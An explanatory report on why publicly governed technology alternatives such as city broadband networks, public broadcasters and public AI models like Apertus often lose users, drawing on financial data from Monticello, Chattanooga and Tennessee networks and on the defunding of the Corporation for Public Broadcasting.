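# Why publicly governed technology alternatives often lose users, and what that means for public AI

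## What counts as a publicly governed alternative, and how adoption is measured

A publicly governed alternative is a product or service that answers to a public body, a non-profit or a community of its users, in a market where private firms also compete. City broadband networks compete with cable companies, and public broadcasters compete with commercial channels and streaming services. Some American states design health insurance plans that are offered alongside ordinary commercial ones, and volunteers write operating systems and office software that anyone may copy. In the 2020s, governments and universities in Switzerland, Spain, Singapore and elsewhere developed their own artificial intelligence (AI) language models as alternatives to those of companies such as OpenAI and Google.

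Many people believe that most users, given the choice, prefer a private product to a publicly governed one. Some evidence supports this, but a few city networks and central-bank payment systems have won most of their market. For AI, the questions are whether people who can choose a private assistant will choose a public one, and how much it matters if they don't. The answers depend on what counts as public and what counts as losing, and writers on the subject use each word to mean several different things.

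### Ownership, funding, governance and licensing

Zolin and Kropp's *Public or Private by Genetics or Design?* (2008) describes three features that make an organisation more or less public. An organisation is publicly owned if a government body holds its assets and has the right to decide about them. It is publicly funded if public money pays for its service, typically through a budget that politicians allocate, and privately funded if its income comes from customers. It is publicly controlled if the government makes its main decisions. Zolin and Kropp suggest testing for control by asking whether the government steps in when the organisation is failing or leaves the outcome to the market. Classifying organisations as public or private on each feature gives eight types, a scheme they take from James Perry and Hal Rainey (1988). A bureau is public on all three, while a government corporation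 is publicly owned and controlled but funded by its customers.

The scheme needs two changes to fit technology. "Control" should become "governance", so that it covers non-profits and user communities as well as governments. Open licensing should be added as a fourth feature, meaning that the owner of a program, text or model gives everyone permission to use it, change it and pass it on. Real services have different combinations of the four features.

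| Example | Who owns it | Who pays | Who governs it | Open licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City broadband network | The city or its utility | Subscribers, often after city borrowing | City council or utility board | No |
| BBC | A public corporation | Households, through a licence fee, plus commercial income | Its board, under a Royal Charter, with an outside regulator | No |
| State-designed health plan | Private insurers | Members' premiums and public subsidies | The state sets the terms; insurers run the plan | No |
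| Volunteer software (the Debian operating system) | Contributors, each for their own work | Donors and sponsors; volunteers give their time | Members, who vote and elect a leader | Yes |
| Apertus, a Swiss language model | Public universities and a national computing centre | Mostly Swiss public money | The same institutions | Yes, including data sources and code |

Defining these alternatives by ownership would exclude the health plan and Debian. Defining them by public funding would exclude Debian and many city networks, and defining them by licence would leave only Debian and Apertus. Governance is the only column in which every case has somebody answerable to the public or to the users, though that accountability is weak for the health plan, where the state writes the terms and private companies do the rest.

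These distinctions now apply to real decisions about AI. In June 2026, Euronews (*Public ownership of AI?*) and Hale (*'It would make 'em rich'*) reported that the US administration was looking at a public stake in AI companies. A shareholding would make the public a part-owner, but the companies' managers would still decide how the models behave unless the shares came with votes or conditions. On December 4, 2026, California arranged for its state and local staff to have access to ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants*), making the government a customer of a private model. Current AI, a non-profit building a free public alternative to the big companies' models, has $400 million committed, and its backers include France and Google's DeepMind (Stanciuc, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, 2026). Public funding does not guarantee public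 governance either. Cominassi and Bani point out in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds* that a model can run on taxpayers' money and still be closed to inspection, with its builder deciding what it is for.

*Dimensions of publicness and organizational performance*, a 2011 review of academic studies, looked at ownership, funding and control together. It reports that publicness affects efficiency and equity, but that the size and even the direction of the effect vary with the characteristics of the studies. This is poor support for any general rule that public organisations perform better or worse.

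### Three ways to lose

A service may have few users, its income may not cover its costs, or a government may close it. These outcomes occur separately more often than one would expect.

A hypothetical city network could serve 10,000 homes and has 3,500 subscribers, each paying $50 a month, which brings in $2.1 million a year. If debt payments and running costs come to $1.8 million, the network covers its costs, even though 65% of the homes it could serve buy from another provider or go without. If those costs come to $2.4 million, it loses $300,000 a year. Adoption, the share of people able to use a service who do use it, is 35% in both cases.

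GPS, the American satellite navigation system, has an enormous number of users but no income from them, because US law and policy require the civilian service to be free of direct user fees, as the government page *Who Pays for GPS?* explains. GPS therefore doesn't cover its costs, but that isn't a useful measure of its adoption.

Wider adoption worsens the finances of some free services. Zolin and Kropp follow a digital library of security documents that a US naval college built for several hundred students, staff and graduates, and that the Department of Homeland Security then wanted to open to about 180,000 people. Most of the cost lay in building the collection, so each extra reader cost little, but serving more readers still required more servers, software licences and support staff. The effect is much stronger for a free AI model, because it must compute every answer afresh.

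Whether a public service closes depends on how it is governed. A government can keep a service with few users running for decades, or close one that people like. Direct File, a free tax-filing website that the US Internal Revenue Service opened in 2024, took roughly 300,000 returns in 2025, and the agency did not offer it in 2026. That was a small share of all American tax returns, but because the service closed, nobody can know how many it would have taken in its tenth year. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024), in *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, argue for a federal AI agency but warn that it would face the same danger, because a technology people rely on every day cannot be removed and replaced every four to eight years.

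### What the usual measures hide

Each field counts users differently. Broadband uses the take rate, the percentage of homes or customers a network could serve that subscribe to it. The imaginary network above has a take rate of 35%. If the city has 25,000 homes, 14% of them subscribe, so a supporter could cite the first figure and a critic the second, and both would be correct. A take rate also depends on the network's age, because people often wait for their existing contracts to run out before switching to a new network.

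Broadcasters measure adoption by reach, the number or share of people who use a service for at least a set time in a set period. With a threshold of fifteen minutes a week, somebody who watches one news bulletin counts the same as somebody who watches every evening. A broadcaster can therefore keep most of its reach while losing much of its viewing time.

Adoption in health insurance is usually measured by enrolment share, the proportion of people buying in a given market who choose a given plan. This excludes people who get insurance elsewhere, such as through an employer. It also doesn't show what kinds of people enrolled. Two plans with equal shares can be in very different financial condition if one has attracted sicker members, a sorting known as risk selection.

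Companies that run AI assistants and social networks report active users, usually the number of accounts that did something in a day, a week or a month. One person may have several accounts. In a monthly count, someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who works with the assistant all day. People who use a model inside another product may not be counted.

Downloads are the weakest of the five measures, though they are the figure most often available for models that anyone can copy. Most such models sit on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish them. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts each request to certain small files that belong to the model, including HEAD requests, which retrieve information about a file without downloading it. Repeat downloads by the same user are counted separately, according to *Publisher Analytics*. An automated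 test that loads a model a thousand times a month can add a thousand downloads, while a company that fetches the model once and serves it to a million customers adds one. All-time totals may also fall, as discussed in a 2026 thread on the site's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models by monthly downloads. In late January 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million, against 900,000 for Pythia and 170,000 for OLMo 3-7B, both from non-profits. Gaps of about seven and thirty-five times are unlikely to come only from how downloads are counted. But the same list gives 14 million to CLAP, a model from the non-profit LAION that links sound to text. Developers build CLAP into other systems, so its higher count doesn't show that the public prefers it to Meta's chatbot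 model.

All five measures also leave out people who benefit without switching. If a cable company cuts its prices because the city has built a network, its customers save money but don't appear in the city's take rate. Economists call this yardstick competition, in which a public supplier puts pressure on private ones by showing what price or quality is achievable.

### Why famous cases mislead

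Counting the winners among well-known public services is a poor way to judge whether publicly governed alternatives lose users, because the biggest winners tend to be left off the list. GPS is one example. Congress gave the core GPS programme over $2 billion in fiscal year 2022. Science Focus' *Why the US keeps paying $2bn a year to keep GPS free* calls the system one of the most heavily used technologies on the planet and notes that many people do not realise who funds it. Tan and colleagues cite it, along with the internet and the Hubble telescope, as proof that public institutions can do difficult technical work. Yet GPS seldom comes up when people ask whether anyone chooses public services over private ones. No private firm has built a mass-market rival to it, so it does not count as an alternative, and the same is true of any public service without private rivals.

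A second reason is that the labels people give to what they use decide which examples come to mind. The political scientist Suzanne Mettler compared the programmes from which Americans had benefited with their answers to the question of whether they had ever used a government social programme. In her table, reproduced in Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011), 60% of those who had taken the tax deduction for mortgage interest said they had not, as did 53.3% of those with student loans. LBO News' *What?* (2011) gives her figures for more visible benefits: 44% for Social Security, the state pension, 40% for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and 25% for food stamps. Some of these people may have known who paid but objected to the words "social program", so the table measures how people label benefits at least as much as it measures ignorance.

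A list of famous cases also leaves out failures that few people noticed. A volunteer program that nobody used leaves an abandoned code repository, and a city that studied a network and dropped the plan leaves some council papers, but no register collects either. The list includes only services prominent enough to have caused a public dispute. Nobody knows whether it omits more successes or more failures, so it cannot show how often public alternatives lose. It can show how a particular one lost or won, if the account includes figures.

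### Public AI

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. A white paper from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025) divides a model's life into stages. In pretraining, the most expensive stage, the model picks up general patterns from a very large body of data. In post-training, developers adapt the model to particular tasks and to people's preferences. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and each request uses computing power.

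A developer who publishes a model's weights, which are a set of files, has an open-weight model. One who also publishes or documents the training code and training data has a fully open model. The weights do nothing until someone runs them. Tan and colleagues give the analogy of a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a private guide to find anything. In AI, the guide is whoever owns or rents the processors. Apertus reaches ordinary users largely because a non-profit called Public AI runs it, with computing power from partners that include Intel and Amazon. The same weights may therefore be public, private or open-source, depending on who runs them and on what terms.

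*An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023), the paper that set out the case for public AI under that name, defined it as "publicly accessible AI models funded, provisioned, and governed by governments or other public bodies". Provisioning a model means running it and supplying it to users. Later definitions are looser. Aspen Digital quotes one from Joshua Tan, one of the paper's four authors, that joins the conditions with "or". Read literally, it might include any free chatbot, because the public can use it. *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) requires open access, public goals and public control, but accepts oversight, funding or direct operation as forms of control. A sensible middle course is to call a model or service public AI if it is open to the public and a public or public-interest body funds, runs or governs it.

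Proponents of public AI point first to market concentration. Sanders and colleagues note that three firms control about two-thirds of the market for the cloud computing used to train and run AI models. Tarkowski and Sieker count 33 models that had passed a very high threshold of training computation by June 2025, two of them made by European companies. They fear that European hospitals, schools and ministries will come to depend on the choices and prices of foreign firms. Private providers can also withdraw free services. Tan and colleagues report that Alibaba ended free access to its coding tool Qwen Code in April 2026. A public model could guarantee access for everyone and set a baseline of price, quality and conduct that companies would have to match. It could also give citizens a say in how it behaves and let researchers study a large model from the inside. Vincent and colleagues add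 that building AI gives a government practical experience that it cannot get from writing rules for others.

Not all of these reasons require a public model to have users. Officials learn from building a model even if nobody uses it, and researchers can still study it. But a public model can set a baseline on price only if customers could credibly leave for it. Vincent and colleagues wrote that public AI must be at least competitive with private options or "risk irrelevance", and then listed what an unpopular model might still do for expertise, science and technical standards. Apertus had made a modest start toward competing with private options. In *What if the Post Office had its own A.I. model?*, Read quotes the journalist Gideon Lichfield's remark that Apertus "is not intended to compete with ChatGPT", and concludes that it is a neat proof of concept but not yet much of an option.

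## Funding: city-owned broadband networks

City broadband is a good first test of why public alternatives lose users, because city networks sell the same service as their private rivals to the same houses, and some cities publish accounts detailed enough to show what went wrong. Some towns borrowed heavily, signed up too few customers and couldn't repay, which is the usual explanation for failure. But other cities borrowed far more and won most of their market.

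### How a city pays for a network

A city that wants to run fibre-optic cable to every home must spend tens of millions of dollars before it has any customers. Few cities have that much money available, so they sell bonds to raise it. *Municipal Fiber in the United States* (Yoo, Lambert and Pfenninger, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the city issues revenue bonds and expects to repay them only from what the network earns. With general obligation bonds, the other common kind, the city draws on its taxes. The bonds typically run for twenty to twenty-five years, roughly the life of the cable. For the first three to five years the city pays only interest, because it is still building the network and signing up customers. After that it must also repay part of the loan each year.

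Most of these costs are fixed. Laying cable down a street costs about the same whether three houses on it subscribe or thirty. Connecting each new home costs extra, about $1,000 in Chattanooga, Tennessee, according to *Correcting Community Fiber Fallacies* (Mitchell, 2017). Once connected, though, a home is cheap to serve, unlike the user of an AI model. Each additional subscriber therefore reduces the share of the debt that every other subscriber has to carry, which is why the take rate matters so much to lenders.

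### Monticello's forecast and its result

Monticello is a Minnesota city of about 13,600 people. Its telephone company, TDS, would not upgrade its slow lines, so in 2008 the city sold $26.4 million in revenue bonds to build its own fibre network.

According to the cash-flow forecast in the documents for investors, the loan would bring in $13.7 million more than the city spent in 2008. Construction and start-up costs would use up $5.6 million of that in 2009, $2.9 million in 2010 and $0.3 million in 2011, leaving $4.9 million, the lowest balance in the forecast. From 2012 the network would take in more than it spent, and the balance would reach $8.1 million by 2015. On paper, the city would never need money from anyone else.

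Then TDS sued. The suit failed, but it delayed construction for more than a year, and TDS used the time to install the upgrades that residents had wanted, as MPR News' *Bondholders set to take big loss on Monticello broadband project* (2013) recounts. The city's service opened in 2010, and a price war followed. Charter, the cable company, charged $60 a month, guaranteed for two years, for a package that cost $145 elsewhere in Minnesota. Community Networks, a news site run by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for locally owned networks, argued that Charter was either engaging in predatory pricing or badly overcharging everyone else. A company with a paid-off network and customers in other towns can keep up such a price longer than a newcomer with a loan to repay.

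| Monticello, 2008–2015 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet customers in 2015 | 2,543 | 1,487 |
| Revenue | $37.7 million | $10.6 million |
| Revenue per customer over the eight years | $14,825 | $7,107 |
| Operating expenses | $33.1 million | $19.5 million |
| Spending on the network itself | $20.4 million | $15.2 million |
| Cash from operations | +$4.0 million | −$7.1 million |

The city spent a quarter less on construction than it had planned, but revenue was only 28% of the forecast because the network had 58% of the expected number of customers and each paid 48% of the expected amount. Even with all the expected customers, revenue at that lower price would have been less than half the forecast.

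Yoo and colleagues also had forecasts for Lafayette, Louisiana, and Windom, Minnesota. Lafayette ended 40% short of its customer target and 49% short on revenue, while Windom ended 10% short on customers and 12% short on revenue. They conclude from the three cases that the number of customers mattered most. The figures for Lafayette and Windom support this conclusion, but in Monticello the price war did at least as much damage as the shortage of customers.

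The debt put the network in a hard position. The loan came to about $10,400 for each of the 2,543 customers in the forecast, and about $17,800 for each of the 1,487 who signed up. Spread evenly over the bonds' 23 years, that is $38 a month for each expected customer and $64 for each actual one, before interest, while Charter was selling its whole package for $60.

At first the city filled the gap with money from liquor store sales. In June 2012 it announced that it would stop paying bondholders (MPR News, *Monticello stops broadband bond payments*, 2012), and in July it defaulted. The following year it offered them $5.75 million, or 22 cents on the dollar. Community Networks' *Monticello Moves Closer to Settlement with Bondholders* reported that, with what remained in a reserve fund, they stood to get about $8 million of their $26 million, and that they had earned a higher interest rate for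 taking this risk. In 2014 the city issued general obligation bonds to pay for the settlement, so its taxpayers ended up backing a debt they were not supposed to be responsible for.

Residents who never subscribed to the city's network also benefited, through yardstick competition. TDS cut its local telephone price from around $40 a month to $25 when the city began offering a rival service, according to Community Networks.

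### Fifteen networks with usable accounts

Monticello is one of fifteen cases in Yoo and colleagues' study. They identified 88 municipal fibre projects operating in 2011 and kept those that had reported their fibre finances separately from the start until 2019 or until they closed. All fifteen were built where at least one private company already sold broadband, so the study tests how city networks do against competitors and provides little evidence about places with no service.

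They measured cash rather than profit. Profit accounting spreads the cost of a network over its lifetime, while lenders want their payments on the due date, and a business can be profitable and still run out of money. To make the cities comparable, they left out transfers from other city funds. They also treated each debt as if the broadband division carried it on its original terms, with no refinancing or default. They then applied three tests:

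1. In the short run, did the network's running total of cash ever fall below zero?
2. At the pace of 2017 to 2019, would it make up any deficit by the date when the original debt falls due?
3. Leaving aside how the city financed construction, would the cash from operations cover the project's cost by that date, once later money is discounted to its present value?

Discounting counts money received later as worth less. In Monticello's forecast, a dollar earned in 2015 was worth 64 cents in 2008.

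No network passed the short-run test. The largest shortfalls ranged from $0.2 million in Tullahoma, Tennessee, to $159.3 million at UTOPIA, a network shared by a group of Utah cities, with a median of $14.6 million. Thirteen of the fifteen networks received outside money, and in six cases some of it came from taxes. Yoo and colleagues infer that every project needed either outside cash or debt relief, which slightly overstates their evidence, because their list of outside funding and refinancing has no entry for Tullahoma or for Pulaski, also in Tennessee. Loans between city departments are also common. In 2025 the council of Fort Dodge, Iowa, approved a loan of up to $3.5 million from its sewer fund to its fibre utility after construction cost more than planned, according to The Messenger's *Internal loan for FD Fiber approved* (2025).

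Two of the fifteen networks passed the second test. Chattanooga already had a surplus of $68.6 million, and Wilson, North Carolina, was on course to clear its $4.7 million deficit in six years, eight years before its debt fell due. Both also passed the third test, along with Lafayette and the Tennessee cities of Clarksville, Jackson, Morristown and Tullahoma. The other eight networks failed all three tests. Monticello's discounted cash from operations averaged $1,965 a year from 2017 to 2019, and at that rate it would need more than 16,000 years to recover its costs. Three cities defaulted and three sold their networks at a loss. Burlington, Vermont, and Dunnellon, Florida, did both.

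Much of the published criticism is aimed at an earlier version from 2017, which covered twenty networks only from 2010 to 2014. Mitchell, who works at the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, objected that more than half of the twenty were three years old or less, or still under construction. A growing network looks worse than a stagnant one on a cash measure. Chattanooga added about 60,000 subscribers in those years, and connecting them cost nearly $60 million, which would take years to recover. Mitchell also found factual errors. The study wrongly listed three cities as facing a large final payment, an error corrected within days, and classed a cable network as fibre. Officials in Wilson and Chattanooga could not reproduce the figures given for their networks. Mitchell also noted that cable and telephone companies support the university centre behind the study, but he did not accuse its researchers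 of corruption.

The 2021 version partly answers this by following each network from its first loan, with at least ten years of data for every one still operating. By Mitchell's account, the 2017 version had concluded that Wilson, Chattanooga and Lafayette would never break even. In the 2021 version, Wilson and Chattanooga pass both long-run tests and Lafayette passes one, so Mitchell was right that five early years were too few. But most of the other networks did not recover with age, and ten of the fifteen were still losing cash in 2017 to 2019 or had already left city hands at a loss.

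The objection about the sample is harder to answer. Seventy-three networks had no usable financial accounts, so nobody knows how they performed. The fifteen networks studied are in larger cities, with a median population of 41,500 against 13,583 for all cities with municipal fibre, and Yoo and colleagues think this biases the sample slightly towards success. Community Networks also objects to the sample in a study of twenty networks by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that the site describes as industry-backed. That study acknowledges that its sample is too small to represent all American city networks, but still draws general conclusions from it.

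A 2019 cut-off also leaves out later growth. UTOPIA had the largest deficit of the fifteen, and its member cities have been paying its debts from other income, including sales taxes. By the end of 2024 it had more than 70,000 subscribers, about half of whom had joined in the previous three or four years. It may become widely used without ever repaying its first loans.

Mitchell objects more broadly that the study leaves out what a network does for a town. When a trucking firm outside Windom considered moving out of state because its telephone company had not delivered a promised connection, the city ran a fibre line to the firm and kept the jobs. Yoo and colleagues reply that a city must pay the principal and interest whatever else its network achieves. They hold the networks to the cities' own standard, since the bond documents in their sample consistently included promises that the projects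 would pay for themselves. This is a fair test of solvency, but a network that fails it may still be worth having, just as a road can be worth keeping even if it earns no revenue.

### Take rates in Tennessee

Better adoption data comes from Tennessee, where the Comptroller of the Treasury audits city networks every year. Its *Report on Broadband Plans and Operations* gives take rates for 21 systems in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. They range from 1.4% in Athens to 61.3% in Chattanooga, with a median of 25%.

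Age accounts for much of the spread in take rates. The nine systems whose first full year of operation was 2010 or earlier have rates from 20.1% to 61.3%, with a median of 42.9%. The median for the twelve newer systems is 12.6%. Knoxville, whose first full year was fiscal 2023, had reached 9.9%. The Comptroller divides broadband customers by all the customers of the city's electric utility, so while Knoxville is still building its network, the denominator includes homes that cannot yet subscribe. But Erwin, which started in 2015, has a rate of 59.8%, while Columbia, which started in 2004, has 20.1%.

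Market shares this large, in competition with cable and telephone companies, do not suggest a general preference for private providers. All nine older systems also increased their net position (what they own minus what they owe) in 2025. But the yearly change in net position resembles profit rather than cash flow, since the cost of the network is spread over its life. Net position can therefore rise in a year when a city is short of money to pay lenders. The six systems in both datasets show the difference between net position and cash.

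| City | Take rate, fiscal 2025 | Change in net position, fiscal 2025 | Average yearly cash flow after debt, 2017–19 | Long-run tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattanooga | 61.3% | +$35.1 million | +$22.7 million | Both |
| Jackson | 53.8% | +$3.5 million | −$1.0 million | Present value only |
| Morristown | 44.2% | +$0.7 million | −$0.9 million | Present value only |
| Tullahoma | 42.9% | +$1.7 million | −$0.5 million | Present value only |
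| Clarksville | 35.6% | +$2.0 million | +$1.3 million | Present value only |
| Pulaski | 34.5% | +$1.9 million | −$0.5 million | Neither |

The system with the highest take rate passed both tests and the one with the lowest passed neither, though Clarksville did better than Pulaski with almost the same take rate. The two datasets are six years apart, so some of these systems may have improved by 2025 in ways the net position figures don't show.

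The take rate, or share of potential customers who subscribe, that a city network needs to break even varies, because a small system with little debt can get by with fewer subscribers than one that borrowed to build on every street. *How Does High-Speed Broadband Benefit a Community?* (Lobo, 2025) reports that early studies put Chattanooga's break-even take rate at 30 to 35%, which the network passed within three years. Fayetteville, with a take rate of 29.1%, had one of the best years in the state relative to its size, and it has largely paid off its older cable network. Athens has only 196 broadband customers and still made a surplus of about $138,000.

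Tennessee's networks are not a random sample of American cities either. State law has allowed only local governments that run an electric utility to enter the business. Each must survey its likely customers and write a business plan showing that the network can survive without subsidy from the electric utility, and the Comptroller judges whether the plan is feasible. By June 2025 the office had reviewed 29 plans from 27 local governments. It judged 25 feasible, could not decide on four, and rejected none. Any screening therefore happens before the review, when cities without an electric utility or a convincing plan don't submit a plan at all. Of the 27 governments, one later sold its system and four never built one, although the Comptroller had judged three of those four governments' plans feasible.

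### What paid for Chattanooga

Chattanooga's network is the best known in the country, and both supporters and critics of city-owned broadband cite it. EPB, the city's electric utility, started its citywide fibre service around 2010 and had about 124,000 broadband customers by 2025. Lobo reports that 70% of homes and over 40% of businesses subscribe. The Comptroller counts differently and reports a rate of 61.3% of electric customers.

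According to *When Narratives Replace Evidence* (Ford, 2026), EPB's network cost $390 million, funded by a $111.6 million federal grant, $229 million from the electric utility and a $50 million loan from the same utility. It therefore didn't start with revenue bonds that only subscribers would repay. Ford, the chief economist of the Phoenix Center, a think tank, calls this a subsidy from taxpayers and from electricity customers who cannot go elsewhere. Mitchell replies that the grant paid for electrical equipment, including about $70 million of automated switches that limit power cuts, and that state and federal bodies forbid electricity revenue from subsidising broadband and carry out audits to check. The broadband division pays the electric division for its use of the fibre. EPB says its electricity prices would be 7% higher without the broadband business.

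Both accounts can be true, because the electric utility took the risk of building the network and the network later repaid it. Yoo and colleagues counted the $280.6 million that the utility had borrowed as broadband debt, as if the network had stood alone. The network still passed their long-run tests, though they left the federal grant out of the cost. A city building a new network can't copy the starting point, an electric utility that needed fibre for its own grid and could carry the debt while subscribers were few. Los Alamos County, New Mexico, is keeping construction costs off subscribers' bills in another way. It is financing its $35 million network with bonds that a sales-type tax will repay, and subscriptions will cover only running costs, according to Community Networks' *Los Alamos Prepares To Light Up Open Access Fiber Network*.

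The larger dispute is over the network's value. An EPB-funded study by Lobo, a finance professor at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, and William Plank, an EPB employee, estimated the benefit to the county at $5.3 billion from 2011 to 2025. Community Networks' *Chattanooga’s Municipal Fiber Network Has Delivered $5.3 Billion in Community Benefits* reports that about 70% of this came from broadband and 20% from the automated electricity grid.

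Lobo values the broadband part at $3.9 billion, of which $3.73 billion comes from a model of the county economy. The model starts with the fibre division's revenue and adds 67 cents of activity elsewhere for each dollar. This treats what residents paid EPB as money the county would not otherwise have had. But the study also shows that Comcast and AT&T sold broadband in the same city, and many EPB customers would have bought from them if EPB hadn't offered it. The model doesn't measure the county's real gain, which is the difference between its economy with EPB's broadband and without it.

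Lobo's estimate of consumer surplus, the gap between what customers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, comes closer to measuring a benefit. Customers of the 300-megabit service would pay about $127 a month and are charged $58. For 119,000 households, the gain is about $98 million a year. This overstates the benefit because it compares EPB's service with having no such service, when the alternative was a slower or more expensive one. But Lobo's fifteen-year total includes the $98 million only once, which understates this part of the benefit.

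Lobo and Plank also credit the network with creating or saving 10,420 jobs. Ford traces this figure to a 2020 paper by Lobo and two co-authors, which found that fast broadband cut unemployment by an average of 0.26 percentage points across Tennessee counties. The effect was 0.45 points in rural counties but statistically indistinguishable from zero in urban ones, and Chattanooga's county is urban. Ford compared the county with a weighted mix of Tennessee counties that had no city network and found 3,749 fewer jobs than expected, which was also statistically indistinguishable from zero. But his margin of error is roughly 17,000 jobs either way, wide enough to include the 10,420 he disputes. His criticism removes the support for the jobs claim but doesn't show that it is false. Neither jobs estimate affects the take rate, which is high by any count.

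### State laws that restrict city networks

Sixteen American states forbid or restrict city broadband by law. Gonsalves's *The State of State Preemption* (2024) and BroadbandNow's *Municipal Broadband Remains Roadblocked In 16 States* (2024) list the same states. The number has been falling, with Arkansas and Washington relaxing their laws in 2021, Colorado in 2023 and Minnesota in 2024. The National League of Cities' *Five Year Review* (2025) found that city broadband was one of only two policy areas it tracked where fewer states overrode local decisions than in 2019.

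Few of these laws are outright bans. Nebraska's comes closest, barring cities from selling broadband unless they are public power suppliers. Nevada's excludes larger cities and counties. Most of the others allow city networks but weaken their finances, and each kind of rule does so at a different point.

Some states give private companies the first chance to provide broadband. In Pennsylvania, a city must first ask the local telephone company for the service it wants, and if the company agrees, it has fourteen months to provide it. The law doesn't consider the company's price or reliability. Monticello had no such rule, but the TDS lawsuit had much the same effect, because TDS had upgraded its own network by the time the city could open its network.

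Other states restrict how cities fund their networks. Alabama bars cities from using local taxes for start-up costs and requires the network to cover its running costs and debt from its own revenue. Florida requires a plan under which revenue exceeds running costs and debt payments within four years. Even Monticello's optimistic forecast showed the network spending more cash than it took in until the fifth year.

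Louisiana, North Carolina, South Carolina and Wisconsin push up the price of city broadband by requiring cities to count, in their prices or accounts, costs that a private company would have but the city does not. Gonsalves calls these phantom costs and notes that they invite lawsuits because there is no agreed way to calculate them. Higher prices lower the take rate, so fewer subscribers share the debt. Virginia's cities may not offer cable television, so they cannot sell the bundle of services that many households buy. Utah in effect limits cities to building networks that private companies sell service over, which is why UTOPIA has no retail customers of its own.

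State laws that limit where city networks can operate also limit how many subscribers they can have. Opelika, Alabama, finished its network in 2014, tried three times to change the state law so that it could serve neighbouring Auburn, and announced in 2018 that it was selling to a private company for $14 million. Wilson, North Carolina, extended its network to the small town of Pinetops. The state legislature then allowed this only until a private company arrived, and Wilson had to stop when one did. The Federal Communications Commission had tried in 2015 to override such limits in North Carolina and Tennessee, but an appeals court ruled that it lacked the power.

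Neither list measures how much these laws reduce take rates, but BroadbandNow counted 47 new community networks that opened between 2021 and September 2024. Twelve of the fifteen networks in Yoo and colleagues' sample, including Chattanooga and Wilson, are in the sixteen states, though some of the laws came after the networks they restrict. Tennessee's rule may even have improved the state's record by excluding cities without an electric utility, which would have had to start as Monticello did, with a loan and no other business to support it.

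## Political control and legal limits: public broadcasting

City networks met political obstacles early, in state laws that limited what they could build and whom they could serve. Public broadcasting shows how politics can also harm a service that has had an audience for decades. A government can withdraw funding, as the US Congress did in 2025, or a regulator can forbid a new service, as Britain's competition authority did to the BBC and two other broadcasters in 2009.

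### Who pays, and what the payer can do

Public broadcasters get their money from some mixture of licence fees, general taxation, grants passed through an intermediary, and donations. The mixture determines who can cut off the money.

The BBC relies mainly on the licence fee. A British household must buy a licence if it watches live television on any channel or uses iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service. When almost everyone watched live television, this worked as a near-universal levy, and a viewer who disliked the BBC still had to pay the fee to watch live programmes on ITV. The fee doesn't depend on a yearly budget vote, but ministers set its level. In 2022 the government froze it for two years while prices were rising fast, which cut the BBC's real income without the government having to object to any programme. The BBC's Royal Charter also expires, currently at the end of 2027, and each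 renewal reopens the question of how to fund the BBC.

The fee also depends on live television viewing, which is declining. Ofcom's *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026), the UK media regulator's annual survey, reports that 54% of people watched live or recorded television in an average week of 2025, down from 71% in 2022. A household that watches only Netflix and on-demand YouTube videos owes nothing, so the BBC can lose income as well as viewers when people give up live television.

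A legislature that funds a broadcaster with tax money can attach conditions or stop paying. Sending the money through an intermediary keeps politicians from choosing how much each station gets, but the legislature still sets the total. Donations don't require a vote, but they depend on how many willing donors live near the station.

American public broadcasting was funded by taxes, grants and donations. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in 1967 to pass federal money to local stations. The stations also received state money and donations, and bought programmes from two national networks, PBS for television and NPR for radio. *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (Folkenflik, 2026), an NPR correspondent's account of his own industry, reports that federal money made up less than 2% of NPR's direct income and, on average, 8 to 10% of public radio stations' budgets. The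 federal share was higher for public television, and rural stations depended most on federal money.

The federal money for public broadcasting that Congress cancelled in 2025 was $1.1 billion for two years, or about $1.60 a year for each American. Britain's licence fee brings in about £3.8 billion a year, or roughly £55 a person. The American figure leaves out state money and donations, which paid most of the cost of public radio, so the gap in total spending is narrower. Money alone doesn't explain why the BBC is so much more prominent at home than American public broadcasting is. The BBC was broadcasting television before Britain had a commercial channel, whereas CPB arrived when commercial networks already had the American audience.

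### What happened when Congress withdrew the money

In April 2025, before Congress pulled CPB's funding, President Donald Trump tried to dismiss three members of its board. A few days later he ordered CPB not to fund NPR or PBS. According to Poynter's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting to close after Congress pulls funding*, CPB replied that it was an independent organisation outside the president's authority. It sued over the dismissals, and the three members stayed in their posts. NPR and several stations sued over the order and won in March 2026.

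By then the victory mattered much less, because in the summer of 2025 Congress had taken back money it had already allocated, as Nieman Reports' *With Cuts to Federal Funding* recounts. Congress had long approved CPB's budget two years in advance, partly to shield it from passing disputes, but it could still cancel the money with a later vote. CPB's legal independence protected it from the president but not from Congress. Sanders and colleagues warned of a similar danger for a federal AI agency.

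CPB's board voted unanimously on December 10 to dissolve the organisation and announced the decision on January 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026). The board could have kept CPB as a shell until a friendlier Congress came along, but CPB's president, Patricia Harrison, said in MPR News' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026) that a surviving CPB would have been "defunded and vulnerable to additional attacks".

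A year after the law passed, more than 500 people in public media had lost their jobs, and PBS had laid off 15% of its staff. To keep its state funding, South Dakota's network had promised to continue broadcasting the legislature's sessions in full, as well as high-school sport and performing arts contests. It cut its newsroom instead, laying off seven of its 11 journalists. The state's funding conditions were enough to direct the cuts at the newsroom, whether or not officials objected to its journalism.

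Then donations rose sharply. South Dakota's network raised a record $8 million and rehired one of its laid-off hosts. KSUT, a rural station in Colorado, made no cuts and put $100,000 into its first endowment. It also received federal aid, which Congress had restored for stations serving tribal audiences.

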